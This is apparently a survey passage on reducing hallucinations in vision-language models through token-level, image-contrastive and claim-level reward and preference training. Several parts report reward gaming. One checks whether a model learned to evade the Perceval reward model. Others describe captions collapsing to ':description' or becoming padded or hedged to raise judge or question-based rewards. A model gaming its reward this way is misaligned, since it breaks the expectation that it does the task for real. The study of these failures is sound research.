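Models that reason at length especially need feedback on individual sentences and tokens. *More Thought, Less Accuracy* found that Qwen2.5-VL-7B's ability to check claims about an image fell towards chance as its reasoning went on. Training usually rewards only the final answer, so a correct answer also reinforces any false descriptions in the reasoning that led to it.

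Min, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Vision-language Models with Perception-centric Process Reward Models*, trained a reward model, Perceval, to find such descriptions. They had Qwen2.5-VL answer questions, mostly about small objects in large images, and used Gemini-2.5-Pro to check each step of the responses. Perceval, itself a fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL, learned to reproduce these checks. It goes through the claims in a response, compares each with the image and then lists the exact phrases that are wrong. A program finds those phrases in the response and sets a mask m_t to 1 for their tokens and 0 for all others. GRPO's advantage A then becomes

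A′_t = A − α × m_t × |A|

where α, between 0 and 1, sets the strength of the penalty.

Suppose the question is which object is on the left, and the VLM reasons that "the blue mug is left of the plate" before correctly answering "the mug". If A is +1 and α is 0.1, the value that Min and colleagues chose, the tokens of the false claim "blue mug" get an advantage of 0.9 and the rest get 1. If the final answer were wrong and A were −1, the "blue mug" tokens would get −1.1. A false claim in a successful response is therefore still reinforced, though slightly less than the words around it. Even at α = 1, its advantage would only fall to zero. If every response in the group earns the same reward, A is zero and a false claim gets no penalty, even if Perceval identifies it.

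Perceval nevertheless improved results on V*, the test of small objects. Accuracy for the 3-billion-parameter model was 60.7% before training, 80.1% after ordinary GRPO and 83.2% with Perceval. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the figures were 62.3%, 84.3% and 86.4%. V* has only 191 images, so the gain over ordinary GRPO is about six more correct answers for the smaller model and four for the larger. Both models also gained about 3 points on MathVision, a set of competition maths problems with pictures, although Min and colleagues had used Perceval only on perception questions. On charts, the smaller model improved and the larger one got slightly worse.

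The strength of the penalty mattered, as tests on the smaller model showed:

| α | V* | RealWorldQA | MathVision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary GRPO) | 80.1% | 62.2% | 23.4% |
| 0.03 | 81.7% | 63.1% | 22.7% |
| 0.1 | 83.2% | 64.9% | 26.3% |
| 0.3 | 78.5% | 61.8% | 22.0% |

At 0.3, the model did worse than without Perceval. Min and colleagues attribute this to penalizing harmless words in each flagged phrase, such as articles and prepositions, as much as the incorrect words. They compared settings on the same benchmarks they report, so the results at 0.1 may be somewhat inflated.

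They also checked for reward hacking, in which a model earns higher rewards without improving. The share of responses that Perceval flagged fell at first and then levelled off, which they take as a sign that the VLM had not learned to evade it. This evidence is weak, since a VLM that had learned to evade only some of Perceval's checks could produce the same curve. The gains on benchmarks with known answers are better evidence of improvement.

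Perceval can also help after training. When it flags a phrase, a program cuts off the response just before that phrase, and the VLM continues from there. With up to 16 rounds, this raised the smaller model's V* accuracy to 89.5%, compared with 85.9% for taking the most common of 16 answers.

### Whether synthetic errors resemble real ones

TLDR was trained on errors that a language model wrote without seeing the image. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *DetailVerifyBench*, argue that such errors are often implausible, so a detector can find them from the text alone. A reward model can then score well without learning to use the image, as happened with the hallucinations inserted into the POVID dataset.

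Park, Kim and Kim (2025), in *HalLoc*, tried to make inserted errors more realistic. Their dataset has about 156,000 samples, labelled with the wrong tokens and the type of error. GPT-4 inserted some wrong details modelled on mistakes VLMs tend to make, such as changing "shelf" to "glass shelf" because the picture contains a glass window. Other details came from wrong answers by two VLMs. Human raters checked 300 samples and found that the marked words were false in 91% of them, so some labels are wrong even when errors are inserted deliberately.

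A small detector trained on HalLoc did well on HalLoc's captions, with F1 scores between 0.64 and 0.76 depending on the kind of error. F1 combines precision, the share of flagged tokens that are wrong, with recall, the share of wrong tokens that the detector flags. But when Park, Kim and Kim heavily blurred objects that the text described correctly, the average estimated probability of hallucination rose only from 19.7% to 20.8%. The objects may have stayed recognisable, or the detector may have relied mainly on the text.

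DetailVerifyBench allows a direct comparison of real and inserted errors. Gemini-3-Pro described 1,000 images, including posters, film frames, charts and screenshots, in captions averaging more than 200 words. Annotators corrected the captions, and their changes marked the real errors. For the synthetic set, Gemini-3-Flash inserted errors into the corrected captions, and GPT-5.2 tried to find them without seeing the image. The program discarded the errors that GPT-5.2 found and repeated the process. The table gives F1 scores for locating wrong tokens.

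| Model | Inserted errors | Real errors |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 0.66 | 0.12 |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 0.64 | 0.10 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.61 | 0.13 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.45 | 0.07 |

Every model did far worse on real errors, even though the filtering had removed the easiest inserted ones. The two sets also differ in difficulty for other reasons. More than a third of the original captions contained no error, and a strong model made the errors in the rest despite its good vision. Even so, performance on inserted errors greatly overstates how well these models find real ones. Inserted errors are more useful for comparing detectors, since models that did well on one set mostly did well on the other.

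Adding synthetic errors to real training data has so far helped little. Schwartz (2026), in *Team eye-be-am at SHROOM-Visions*, fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter VLM on about 15,000 real outputs in which people had marked the hallucinations. Adding synthetic examples raised the correlation between its scores and human marks from 0.451 to 0.457, a difference that could be due to chance. Schwartz notes that the synthetic data had a very different mix of error types from real outputs. On the final test, the small detector reached 0.454, compared with 0.355 for a model about 100 times larger that was given only instructions. The final detector was trained on both kinds of data, but the earlier comparison suggests that most of its performance came from the human labels.

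### Errors that the labeller misses

Labelling a model's own outputs avoids artificial errors, but if an AI does the labelling, its mistakes become part of the reward. Jing and Du argue that LLaVA-1.5 is more reliable when it checks a short fact than when it writes a description, but they did not measure how often its labels were right. LLaVA-1.5-7B did little better than chance on Chodavarapu's two-option spatial questions, so many of the relation labels may be wrong. The labels still seem to contain some information, since removing the relation reward made results worse. FaithScore, an evaluation metric, also breaks captions into simple facts and has AI models check them, so it could miss the same errors as the training labels. Tests that use human annotations of the objects in each image don't have this weakness, but they cover only objects.

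Perceval's labels come from Gemini-2.5-Pro, a much stronger model than Qwen2.5-VL, whose responses it checked. The labels are useful because Gemini-2.5-Pro can probably see many things that Qwen2.5-VL misreads. DetailVerifyBench suggests that labels are much less accurate without this advantage. When Gemini-3-Pro checked its own captions, it found about 10% of the wrong tokens, and only 13% of the tokens it flagged were wrong. A penalty based on such labels would fall mostly on correct words. GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.5 did about as badly on the same captions, so using a different model doesn't solve the problem. AI labels can therefore help a weaker VLM catch up, but they offer much less to a VLM that already sees as well as its labeller.

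Signals from inside a VLM may offer another way to find errors. *Beyond the Global Scores* (2026) found that when three open VLMs named an object that wasn't there, their attention was spread widely over the image and the word didn't closely match any patch. The study covered only invented objects. A wrong colour could produce different signals, because a VLM that calls a red mug blue may still be attending to the mug.

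Human labels avoid both problems but cost money. Wang and colleagues paid 12 yuan to label each correct caption and 17 yuan to label each one with errors. The labels also go out of date, because they describe the mistakes of one model at one stage of training. Yan and colleagues warn that new labels may be necessary for a VLM that makes different mistakes.

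## Preference training that depends on the image

Feedback on individual words shows a VLM which ones to avoid, but the VLM can learn to avoid them without using the image. DPO allows this because its loss depends only on how much training has changed the probabilities of two answers, and nothing in the loss requires those changes to depend on the image.

In the earlier DPO example, the loss fell because training made the correct mug caption more likely and the colour-swapped one less likely. The loss would have fallen just as far if the model had made the same changes for every photograph, including one of a blue mug and a red plate. Across a dataset, this shortcut works only if the better answers have something in common, which they often do. In the POVID dataset, for example, many of the inserted errors read like digressions, so a VLM can lower its loss by digressing less.

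### Training with the images removed

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) tested in *mDPO* whether DPO uses the images at all. They trained Bunny, an open VLM with 3 billion parameters, on 10,000 preference pairs, then repeated the training with every image removed. Both versions received images in the test, MMHal-Bench, where GPT-4 grades answers from 0 to 6. The version trained without images scored about the same or slightly better. Ordinary DPO had raised the score only from 2.11 to 2.28, so there was little improvement for the images to explain. With LLaVA-1.5-7B, ordinary DPO raised the hallucination rate from 57% to 65%.

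Their remedy, mDPO, adds a comparison in which the answer stays the same and the image changes. Let m be the true image, m′ a degraded copy, q the question and y_w the preferred answer:

image loss = −log σ( β log[π(y_w | m, q) / π_ref(y_w | m, q)] − β log[π(y_w | m′, q) / π_ref(y_w | m′, q)] )

If training makes the answer more likely by the same factor with both images, the two terms cancel and the loss stays at its starting value of 0.69. The loss falls only if the model responds differently to the two images. mDPO adds this loss to ordinary DPO, along with an anchor term that discourages the model from making the preferred answer less likely than before. DPO alone allows the preferred answer to become less likely, as long as the probability of the rejected answer falls by a larger factor.

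Wang and colleagues used a random crop of less than 20% of the original image as the degraded copy. The last column of the table comes from a separate test and gives the share of image descriptions that mention an object that isn't in the image.

| Bunny | MMHal-Bench score | Hallucination rate | Descriptions with an absent object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 2.11 | 58% | 43.0% |
| DPO | 2.28 | 56% | 44.3% |
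| mDPO | 2.96 | 42% | 27.0% |
| mDPO without the image loss | 2.36 | 53% | 40.3% |
| mDPO without the anchor | 2.50 | 48% | 34.3% |

The image loss accounts for most of the improvement. Hallucinations may have fallen partly because mDPO's descriptions mention fewer objects. On another set of images, they covered 67.4% of the objects, compared with 74.1% for DPO's.

About half of mDPO's gain over DPO on MMHal-Bench came from questions that assume something false about the image. Scores on relations rose from 2.67 to 3.25, but the score on attributes fell from 3.92 before training to 3.25 with DPO and 3.08 with mDPO. Each type has only 12 questions, so these figures are weak evidence, but cropping gives a model little reason to learn colours. If the crop leaves out the mug, the model can tell the two images apart because one has no mug. Even that may be difficult, since Wu, Wang and He (2026)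 found in *PEA-DPO* that models often fail to distinguish an image from a copy with critical content removed.

### Human corrections

An earlier method, *RLHF-V* (Yu, Yao and colleagues, 2023), reduced the clues in the text instead. Annotators corrected only the wrong segments of a response. The corrected text became the preferred answer and the original the rejected one, so the two had nearly the same wording and style. They corrected about 1,400 responses from the VLM Muffin, which averaged 64 words and 2.65 corrected segments each. Objects made up 41% of the corrections, positions 20%, numbers 17% and attributes 10%.

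RLHF-V then gives the corrected segments more weight in DPO by replacing the usual log-probability of an answer with

log π(y | x) = (1/N) × [ Σ_unchanged log p_i + γ × Σ_corrected log p_i ]

where p_i is the probability of token i, N is the number of unchanged tokens plus γ times the number of corrected ones, and γ is 5. In "a red mug to the left of a blue plate", corrected from the colour-swapped version, two of the ten words differ. Counting each word as one token, the two colours get 10/18 of the weight, or 56%, instead of 20%.

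In a human evaluation of 146 responses, the share with an object hallucination fell from 33.6% to 21.9%, a relative reduction of 34.8%. The share with any hallucination fell from 74.7% to 55.5%. Fine-tuning on VQAv2, a set of questions with human answers, alone lowered the second share to 65.1%, half of the total improvement, but did not reduce object hallucinations.

The extra weight mattered less than the corrections. With plain DPO on the same pairs, 57.5% of responses had a hallucination, which was three more responses than with weighting. Weighting reduced position errors from 11.6% to 7.5% but increased number errors from 11.6% to 14.4%.

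Yu and colleagues also tested whether RLHF-V still relied on expectations, such as that a street will have people in it. They compared how often models invented common objects across all images and in scenes where those objects are typical. The rate was 1.7 percentage points higher in the typical scenes for RLHF-V and 9.2 points higher for LLaVA-1.5, which they take as evidence that RLHF-V is more robust. But RLHF-V invented far fewer of these objects overall, and in relative terms both models' rates were just over 40% higher in the typical scenes. RLHF-V's remaining errors therefore depended on expectations about as much as LLaVA-1.5's.

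### Rewarding tokens that depend on the image

Token Preference Optimization (TPO) looks for the important words automatically. In *Token Preference Optimization with Self-Calibrated Visual-Anchored Rewards for Hallucination Mitigation*, Gu, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained on about 5,000 of RLHF-V's corrected pairs but did not use the marks showing which segments had changed, so the method still needs human corrections, but not labels for individual words.

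For each token, TPO compares the model's logit, its raw score before the softmax, with the true image and with a noisy copy:

s_i = logit(token i | image) − logit(token i | noisy image)

TPO turns the difference s_i into a factor c_i, which is 0.5 + σ(s_i) in the preferred answer and 1.5 − σ(s_i) in the rejected one. It then multiplies each token's probability by this factor. Because DPO works with logarithms, this adds log(c_i / c_i,ref) to the token's usual log-ratio, where c_i,ref comes from the frozen copy of the model.

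Take the tokens "a" and "red" in the preferred caption, and suppose that training makes only "red" more dependent on the image:

| Token | s before | c before | s after | c after | Added term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "a" | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| "red" | 0.5 | 1.12 | 2 | 1.38 | 0.21 |

At the start of training, the added term is zero for every token, even for highly visual words. TPO therefore rewards the model for becoming more dependent on the image, rather than simply giving visual words more weight.

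The formula for rejected answers is harder to justify. If "blue" is the wrong answer for a photograph of a red mug and its s rises from 0.5 to 2, its factor falls from 0.88 to 0.62 and the loss goes down. But a higher s means that the true image supports "blue" more than the noisy one does, when the true image should make "blue" less likely. Applying the factor only to rejected answers still reduced the hallucination rate on MMHal-Bench to 53%, compared with 58% for DPO and 51% for the full method.

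The best evidence that TPO makes models use the image more comes from HallusionBench, which includes questions about manually edited pictures. On these, LLaVA-1.5-7B scored 41.2% before training, 37.2% after DPO and 48.4% after TPO. On the original pictures, where general knowledge helps more, it scored 41.8% after TPO, slightly below its 42.6% before training. TPO's advantage over DPO on edited pictures was much smaller for the stronger Qwen2-VL-7B, which scored 50.0% after TPO and 49.3% after DPO.

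The token scores may not work as intended. TPO still clearly beat DPO when Gu and colleagues set the noise to zero, although the two images were then nearly identical. They attribute this to small losses from converting the image between formats. Training also raised the average s in reference answers from 1.83 to 5.72 for nouns and adjectives and from 0.90 to 4.87 for other words, so the model did not become more selective about which words depend on the image.

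### Using the model's own encoder as a judge

FiSAO (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025, *Fine-Grained Verifiers*) takes its token rewards from the VLM's own image encoder. In LLaVA-1.5, that encoder comes from CLIP, whose text encoder can produce a vector for a word such as "mug". The word's score is the dot product of that vector with the image vector. On captions of 5,000 photographs, these word scores separated real objects from invented ones better than scores for whole sentences did.

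To set thresholds, they use object labels to find the average score of correctly named objects, μ_correct, and of invented ones, μ_invented. FiSAO then trains the VLM with PPO. Apart from a KL penalty, the reward for a word on a list of common objects depends on its score S and a margin λ:

- If S < μ_invented − λ, the word gets a penalty.
- If S > μ_correct + λ, the word gets a positive reward.
- Otherwise, the word gets zero.

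Words that are not on the list also get zero. The method needs object labels to set the thresholds, but no preference pairs.

With λ = 10, the share of LLaVA-1.5's captions that named an absent object fell from 54.3% to 39.9%. The share was 53.3% with λ = 5 and 56.5% with λ = 20, so the improvement depended on choosing the margin well. Accuracy on POPE, which asks whether objects are present, stayed almost the same, at 85.7% compared with 85.9%.

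In its present form, FiSAO can penalise an invented object, such as a spoon that isn't in the photograph, but it cannot correct the binding errors for which CLIP is known, such as giving a mug the plate's colour. "A red mug to the left of a blue plate" and its colour-swapped version receive the same object rewards, because both name a mug and a plate. Adding colours to the list of rewarded words would not help, because "red" and "blue" each match something in the photograph. A correction such as LABCLIP's matrix would not help either, because the vector for "blue" alone doesn't indicate which object is supposed to be blue. FiSAO could score whole phrases such as "blue mug", but it would then depend on CLIP to match colours to objects, which CLIP does badly.

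### Changing one detail of the image

A preference pair tests colour only if its two images differ in colour and little else. In *Symmetrical Visual Contrastive Optimization*, Wu, Sun and colleagues (2025) argue that when an image is degraded by cropping or noise, a model can reject it because it looks unnatural. They instead assembled about 11,000 pairs of images that differ in an object, an attribute, a count or a position.

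Each image has its own correct caption. In the mug example, "red mug" would be right for the original photograph and "blue mug" for the edited one. The S-VCO training loss uses each pair in both directions, so a model gains nothing overall by always favouring one caption or the unedited image. The table shows the average relative improvement across a set of benchmarks.

| Training | LLaVA-1.5-7B | LLaVA-NeXT-Interleave-7B |
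|---|---|---|
| DPO, ordinary pairs | +0.8% | −0.1% |
| mDPO, ordinary pairs | +2.3% | +1.9% |
| DPO, minimally different pairs | +7.5% | +4.7% |
| mDPO, minimally different pairs | +1.4% | +4.7% |
| S-VCO, minimally different pairs | +12.2% | +8.6% |

Better pairs helped even plain DPO. Using each pair in only one direction reduced S-VCO's gain on the second model from 8.6% to 6.0%. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same images and captions made that model 2.0% worse, so the benefit came from the comparisons and not just the extra examples.

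Deng, Zou and colleagues (2026) ran a better-controlled test in *Learning from Fine-Grained Visual Discrepancies*. They trained two VLMs with six losses, each on two sets of image pairs built from the same source data. In one set, a generator had drawn the second image from a text description, while in the other, an image editor had changed one detail of the original. The edited images had an average CLIP similarity to the originals of 94.7 out of 100, compared with 72.9 for the generated ones.

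The paper introducing IC-VCO also identifies a mathematical problem with comparing images. The term in DPO's derivation that depends only on the input no longer cancels if the images differ, and losses such as mDPO's omit it. IC-VCO shows the model both images at once and adds an instruction such as "respond based on the first image". Both answers then have the same input, and changing "first" to "second" reverses the preference. The method also trains on single images because people normally use the model that way.

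The importance of the missing term is uncertain. With single images, comparing two answers scored 2.0 points higher than comparing two images when the images were generated, and 0.6 points higher when they were edited. But the two comparisons also require the model to distinguish different things, so the missing term may not explain the whole difference.

IC-VCO had the best overall score on both models. Editing the images instead of generating them raised that score by only 0.5 to 0.6 points. The table shows its results with edited images on the AMBER and CRPE benchmarks.

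| Test | LLaVA-NeXT-Interleave-7B, before | After | LLaVA-OneVision-7B, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existence (AMBER) | 89.0 | 92.7 | 91.7 | 97.1 |
| Attributes (AMBER) | 80.0 | 82.2 | 84.1 | 88.0 |
| Relations (AMBER) | 74.5 | 70.5 | 76.0 | 74.0 |
| Relations (CRPE) | 60.2 | 64.9 | 65.3 | 72.5 |

Scores on attributes improved less than scores on existence, and the two tests of relations gave conflicting results. These gains include the effect of the training method, so the next table isolates the effect of editing by comparing results for edited and generated images on AMBER, averaged over all six losses.

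| Change from using edited images | LLaVA-NeXT-Interleave-7B | LLaVA-OneVision-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | +4.7 | +1.5 |
| Attributes | +0.8 | −1.2 |
| Relations | −2.4 | −0.6 |

Only existence improved on both models, even though more than half of the edits changed an attribute, so precise edits don't guarantee better attribute binding. Most of the edits may also have been poor practice for binding. Turning a lone red mug blue teaches a model to recognise colours, but doesn't require it to work out which of two objects has which colour.

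For relations, a simpler explanation, which Deng and colleagues also suggest, is that the training data contained few examples. Only 828 of the 19,453 edits, about 4%, changed a relation. Such edits are hard to make. In *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026), 88.9% of images edited to change a colour were acceptable, but only 38.5% of those edited to change a spatial relation were. Some of the rejected images were ambiguous or of poor quality, so editors' failure to move objects does not explain the whole difference.

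Simple image edits are cheap. *Distill the Visual Evidence, Not Just the Answer* (2026), which uses edited images for a different kind of training, produced 4,396 successful edits to single objects or attributes for about 643 yuan, or roughly 0.15 yuan each. Human labels for DetailVerifyBench cost about a hundred times as much per caption. Beyond photographs, *Learning More from Less* (2026) applies paired text and image losses to altered charts, and *Compositional Text-to-Image Generation Via Region-aware Bimodal Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) adapts two-sided preference training to image generators.

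Preference training can improve accuracy on relations when the preference pairs target them. *Mechanistic Diagnostics of Spatial Lexical Bias* (2026) used DPO on pairs about left and right while keeping the image encoder frozen. LLaVA-1.6-7B's average accuracy on two-option spatial questions rose by 17.4 points to 88.5%. The training did not include images of objects on or under one another, and on these the gain across models was 1 point with two answer options and 7 points with four.

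## Rewards that check captions claim by claim

A model can avoid penalties for false statements by writing less, as Jing and Du's model may have done. Labels on tokens don't prevent this, because a caption that omits the chip in the mug has no token for the chip that could be labeled. Some researchers therefore split captions into claims, the smallest statements that someone can check separately against the image. They measure how many of the claims are true and how much of the image the caption covers.

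### Precision and recall for one photograph

A language model usually splits the caption into claims. Each claim has to make sense by itself, so "it is red" becomes "the mug is red". A VLM then checks each claim against the image. Precision is the share of claims that are true. Measuring recall requires a list of the facts a complete caption would contain, usually taken from a detailed reference caption. Recall is the share of those facts that the caption being scored covers.

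Suppose the reference for the mug photograph contains six facts: there is a mug, there is a plate, the mug is red, the plate is blue, the mug is to the left of the plate, and the rim has a chip. The caption "a blue mug to the left of a plate" makes four claims: there is a mug, there is a plate, the mug is blue, and the mug is to the left of the plate. Three are true, so precision is 3/4. Those three cover three of the six facts, so recall is 3/6. F1 combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

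| Caption | Claims | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "a blue mug to the left of a plate" | 4 | 75% | 50% | 0.60 |
| "a mug to the left of a plate" | 3 | 100% | 50% | 0.67 |
| "a mug and a plate" | 2 | 100% | 33% | 0.50 |
| "a red mug to the left of a blue plate" | 5 | 100% | 83% | 0.91 |

Dropping the false colour raises precision without losing any correct information. But a model that can't identify the false claim may drop every claim it has low confidence in, often colours and positions. The result is "a mug and a plate", which has perfect precision but no attributes or relations. A reward for precision alone would rate it as highly as the last caption in the table.

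Splitting a caption into claims also exposes binding errors. The colour-swapped caption, "a blue mug to the left of a red plate", contains five claims, two of them false, so its precision is 60%. This method works only if the verifier can identify which object is red.

### DCScore and DeCapBench

In *Painting with Words*, Ye, Zeng and colleagues (2025) built DCScore, a metric that checks captions claim by claim. Human experts split the reference caption into claims, and a language model splits the generated one. The language model then matches the two lists, and GPT-4o answers "yes" or "no" to whether each generated claim fits the image. The score averages two F1 values, one for all claims and one for only those that describe the image.

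References are never complete, so DCScore also gives credit for true details that the reference lacks:

recall = (matched claims + true extra claims) / (reference facts + true extra claims)

If the four-claim caption also correctly mentioned that the table is wooden, its recall would rise from 3/6 to 4/7, or 57%. The formula's weakness is that ten true remarks about the table and the wall would raise recall to 13/16, or 81%, and precision to 13/14, even though the caption would still call the mug blue and leave out the chip.

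DCScore's correlation with annotators' ratings of 500 captions was 0.66, while the next-best metric reached 0.42. FaithScore, which Jing and Du used, reached 0.19, perhaps because it measures precision and ignores omissions. DCScore's correlation fell to 0.55 when the references were short, COCO-style captions rather than detailed ones.

DeCapBench applies the metric to 400 images with detailed, human-curated captions. Ye and colleagues compared its ranking of 13 VLMs with ratings from an arena, a public site where people vote for the better of two responses. The ratings came from over 1,000 votes on image descriptions. The rank correlation was 0.90, where 1 would mean the same order. A benchmark can rank models well even if it often misjudges single captions, because many of its mistakes average out over 400 images. A reward has to compare individual captions, so the 0.66 is more relevant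 to training.

### FeedQuill: one reward for accuracy, one for detail

The same researchers turned claim checking into a training method, FeedQuill. A VLM writes several responses to each prompt, a language model splits them into claims, and several open VLMs judge each claim. FeedQuill then builds two sets of preference pairs. In one, the preferred response has the larger share of correct claims, and in the other, it has more claims. FeedQuill trains a separate reward model on each set and uses PPO to maximise the sum of their scores.

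The reward for detail is only a rough substitute for recall, since it counts claims without checking whether they are true or important. The ablation shows what happens when it acts alone:

| Reward | LLaVA-1.5-7B on DeCapBench | LLaVA-1.5-13B on DeCapBench |
|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 24.5 | 25.6 |
| Share of correct claims | 25.2 | 26.2 |
| Number of claims | 10.0 | 15.1 |
| Both | 34.5 | 37.7 |

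Rewarding correctness and quantity together added 10 to 12 points, whereas rewarding correctness alone barely helped and rewarding quantity alone made scores much worse. With both rewards, the share of LLaVA-1.5-7B's captions that named an absent object also fell from 47.8% to 5.1%. Starting from the stronger LLaVA-OneVision-7B, FeedQuill scored 55.7 on DeCapBench, above GPT-4o's 53.4. The benchmark may favour FeedQuill because it splits captions into claims the same way FeedQuill's training does, although the two use different verifiers.

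FeedQuill's preference pairs also seem to contain fewer of the textual cues that spoil other datasets. Ye and colleagues trained reward models on six existing preference datasets and tested each on all six. The one trained on POVID was right on 99.5% of POVID's pairs but 31% of RLHF-V's corrections. Across the six tests, these models averaged 55 to 65%. A reward model trained on 10,000 FeedQuill pairs, and on none of the six datasets, averaged 71%. FeedQuill's pairs compare responses that VLMs wrote, not edited ones like POVID's.

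### Comparing a caption with a reference

*ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) checks only the points on which two captions disagree. The judge, Gemini 3 Pro, receives an image, a caption from the VLM in training and a reference caption that Gemini wrote earlier. It lists the differences and uses the image to decide which caption, if either, is right about each. The reference can also be wrong, so the judge uses it only to find points to check. Each error has a weight of 1 for a matter of style, 1.25 for an omission or 1.6 for a false statement.

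Let D be the number of differences, and let E_caption and E_reference be the total weights of each side's errors. The method has two versions of the reward:

relative = ½ − ½ × (E_caption − E_reference) / (1.6 × D)

actor-only = 1 − E_caption / (1.6 × D)

If the judge finds no differences, the caption gets a neutral reward, so that a vague caption can't earn full marks by avoiding disagreement.

Suppose the reference mentions a red mug with a chipped rim but wrongly calls the plate white. The VLM's caption leaves out the chip and gets the plate right. Its reward then depends on the mug:

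| Mug's colour in the caption | Relative | Actor-only |
|---|---|---|
| "blue" | 0.37 | 0.41 |
| not mentioned | 0.41 | 0.48 |
| "red" | 0.55 | 0.61 |

Leaving out the colour raises the reward much less than correcting it, because the omission still counts as an error. The relative reward is also higher when the VLM is right where the reference is wrong or incomplete, which encourages the VLM to add detail. The actor-only reward doesn't count the reference's errors and produces more cautious captions.

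The researchers compared both versions with two holistic rewards, in which Gemini scored the whole caption from 0 to 10, one with a reference and one without. All four runs started from the same Qwen3-VL-32B model, fine-tuned on captions written by Gemini, and used GRPO on the same 10,000 images. On 160 test images with human captions, the holistic rewards quickly reduced hallucinations, but the captions became much shorter and omitted more facts. The effect was stronger without a reference.

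A shorter caption contains fewer statements that could be wrong, and a judge easily overlooks what is missing. Gemini found 0.80 missing facts per caption when it checked one model's captions against human references, but only 0.44 when it checked them without the references. The holistic prompt also included an instruction to penalise hallucinations more than omissions, so a different prompt might have shortened the captions less.

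The table gives F1 scores on CAPability, a public captioning benchmark.

| Training | Colour | Counting | Spatial relations | Average of nine categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen3-VL-32B | 74.4 | 43.5 | 58.9 | 69.0 |
| Fine-tuned on Gemini's captions | 71.0 | 44.1 | 57.9 | 69.5 |
| Holistic, with reference | 70.7 | 37.0 | 57.2 | 67.9 |
| Holistic, without reference | 67.8 | 31.1 | 55.6 | 65.8 |
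| Relative | 71.7 | 49.8 | 64.2 | 71.5 |
| Actor-only | 72.1 | 45.6 | 59.0 | 69.3 |

The relative reward clearly improved counting and spatial relations. The image encoder stayed frozen, so the gain came from better use of the features it already produced. Performance on colour hardly improved, and it remained below the original model's in every trained version.

The weights control how readily the model guesses. If a wrong colour is penalised no more than a missing one, the model does no worse by guessing than by leaving the colour out. With the relative reward and equal weights for all errors, captions averaged 2.18 hallucinations and 0.49 missing facts. With the standard weights, the figures were 1.60 and 0.76, and with weights of 1, 1.5 and 2 they were 1.32 and 0.92.

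### Training for precision or recall alone

Gao, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Claim-Level Rubric Rewards for Video Caption Reinforcement Learning*, tested the precision and recall parts of their reward separately. Their method, CuRe, sorts the claims in a video caption into ten categories, such as actions, attributes and relations. It computes precision and recall in each category, averages each measure across categories with extra weight on actions, and combines the averages as 0.7 × precision + 0.3 × recall. The table shows scores on DREAM-1K, a video captioning benchmark. Every version trained with GRPO started from the same fine-tuned model.

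| Reward | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (fine-tuned model) | 31.4 | 38.8 | 34.7 |
| Holistic | 36.5 | 38.4 | 37.4 |
| Precision only | 43.1 | 34.6 | 38.4 |
| Recall only | 36.4 | 39.9 | 38.1 |
| Full CuRe | 48.2 | 36.3 | 41.4 |

Training for precision alone and training for recall alone gave almost the same F1. F1 alone doesn't show that the model trained for precision includes less in its captions and is right more often, while the model trained for recall covers more and makes more mistakes.

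The full version had the best F1, but its recall was lower than before reinforcement learning. It was also more precise than the version trained only for precision, which is hard to explain by the precision reward alone. Gao and colleagues list a penalty for making too many claims only for the full version, so that penalty may account for part of its lead. Each result comes from a single training run. The holistic reward barely reduced recall here, so the severe shortening in *ClaimDiff-RL* doesn't happen with every holistic judge.

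### Can someone answer questions from the caption?

*CapRL* (Xing, Dong and colleagues, 2025) scores a caption by how well it can be used to answer questions about the image, without listing the caption's claims. The VLM writes a caption, a small text-only model answers multiple-choice questions using the caption but not the image, and the share of correct answers becomes the reward for GRPO. CapRL shuffles the answer options each time because the text-only model favours some positions.

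A large VLM writes the questions, and Qwen2.5-VL-3B filters them. A question stays only if this smaller model answers it correctly with the image and incorrectly without it. Testing without the image removes questions that the model can answer from general knowledge. But requiring a correct answer with the image also removes questions about details that the smaller model can't see. If it misses the chip in the mug, no question about the chip will reach the training set.

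This reward penalises binding errors when a question covers them. If a caption wrongly says "a blue mug to the left of a red plate", a text-only model that reads it will answer "blue" when asked for the mug's colour, and the caption gets no credit for that question. If the caption also invents a spoon, the reward stays the same unless a question involves spoons. The reward therefore measures recall of the facts in the questions, but it reflects precision only where a false claim leads to a wrong answer.

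CapRL training raised Qwen2.5-VL-3B's average score from 39.9 to 48.3, the same as Qwen2.5-VL-72B's, on a set of benchmarks where a text-only model answers questions from captions. This test closely resembles the reward, but Xing and colleagues also provide independent evidence. They trained new VLMs on the same images with different captions, and the models trained on CapRL's captions scored 2.0 to 2.8 points higher on average than those trained on two established caption datasets.

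One question per image gave most of the benefit. On a smaller set of benchmarks, the score rose from 40.6 to 48.0 with one question and to 48.5 with three. The VLM doesn't see the question when it writes the caption, so it probably has to describe anything it might be asked about.

Rewards from judges did worse. With one reward model, captions shrank until the VLM wrote only ":description". With Qwen2.5-VL-3B as the judge, the captions grew into long passages mostly unrelated to the image.

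The evidence is mixed on whether question-based rewards increase hallucination. *CCCaption* (Tang, Wang et al., 2026) found that captions became less correct late in training with such rewards, even as the reward kept rising. It adds a second reward for the share of a caption's claims that the image supports. By contrast, *CapRL++* (Yang, Xing et al., 2026) reports that on still images factuality rose slightly, from 79.3 to 80.5, as coverage rose from 59.3 to 73.7.

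On video, Yang and colleagues found a clearer trade-off. In a test of how well captions describe objects, recall rose from 29.9 to 54.8 and precision fell from 80.3 to 70.6. They attribute part of the fall to correct details that the reference captions lack, but also acknowledge occasional hallucinations.

### Padding and hedging

Question-based rewards favor longer responses, since each added detail might answer a question and a false one often goes unpenalized. When Yang and colleagues trained a VLM on video without a limit on length, more than 30% of responses grew so long that they were cut off. Their length reward stopped this growth. It gives full credit up to 2,048 tokens and none above 3,072, so it prevents extremely long responses but not ordinary padding.

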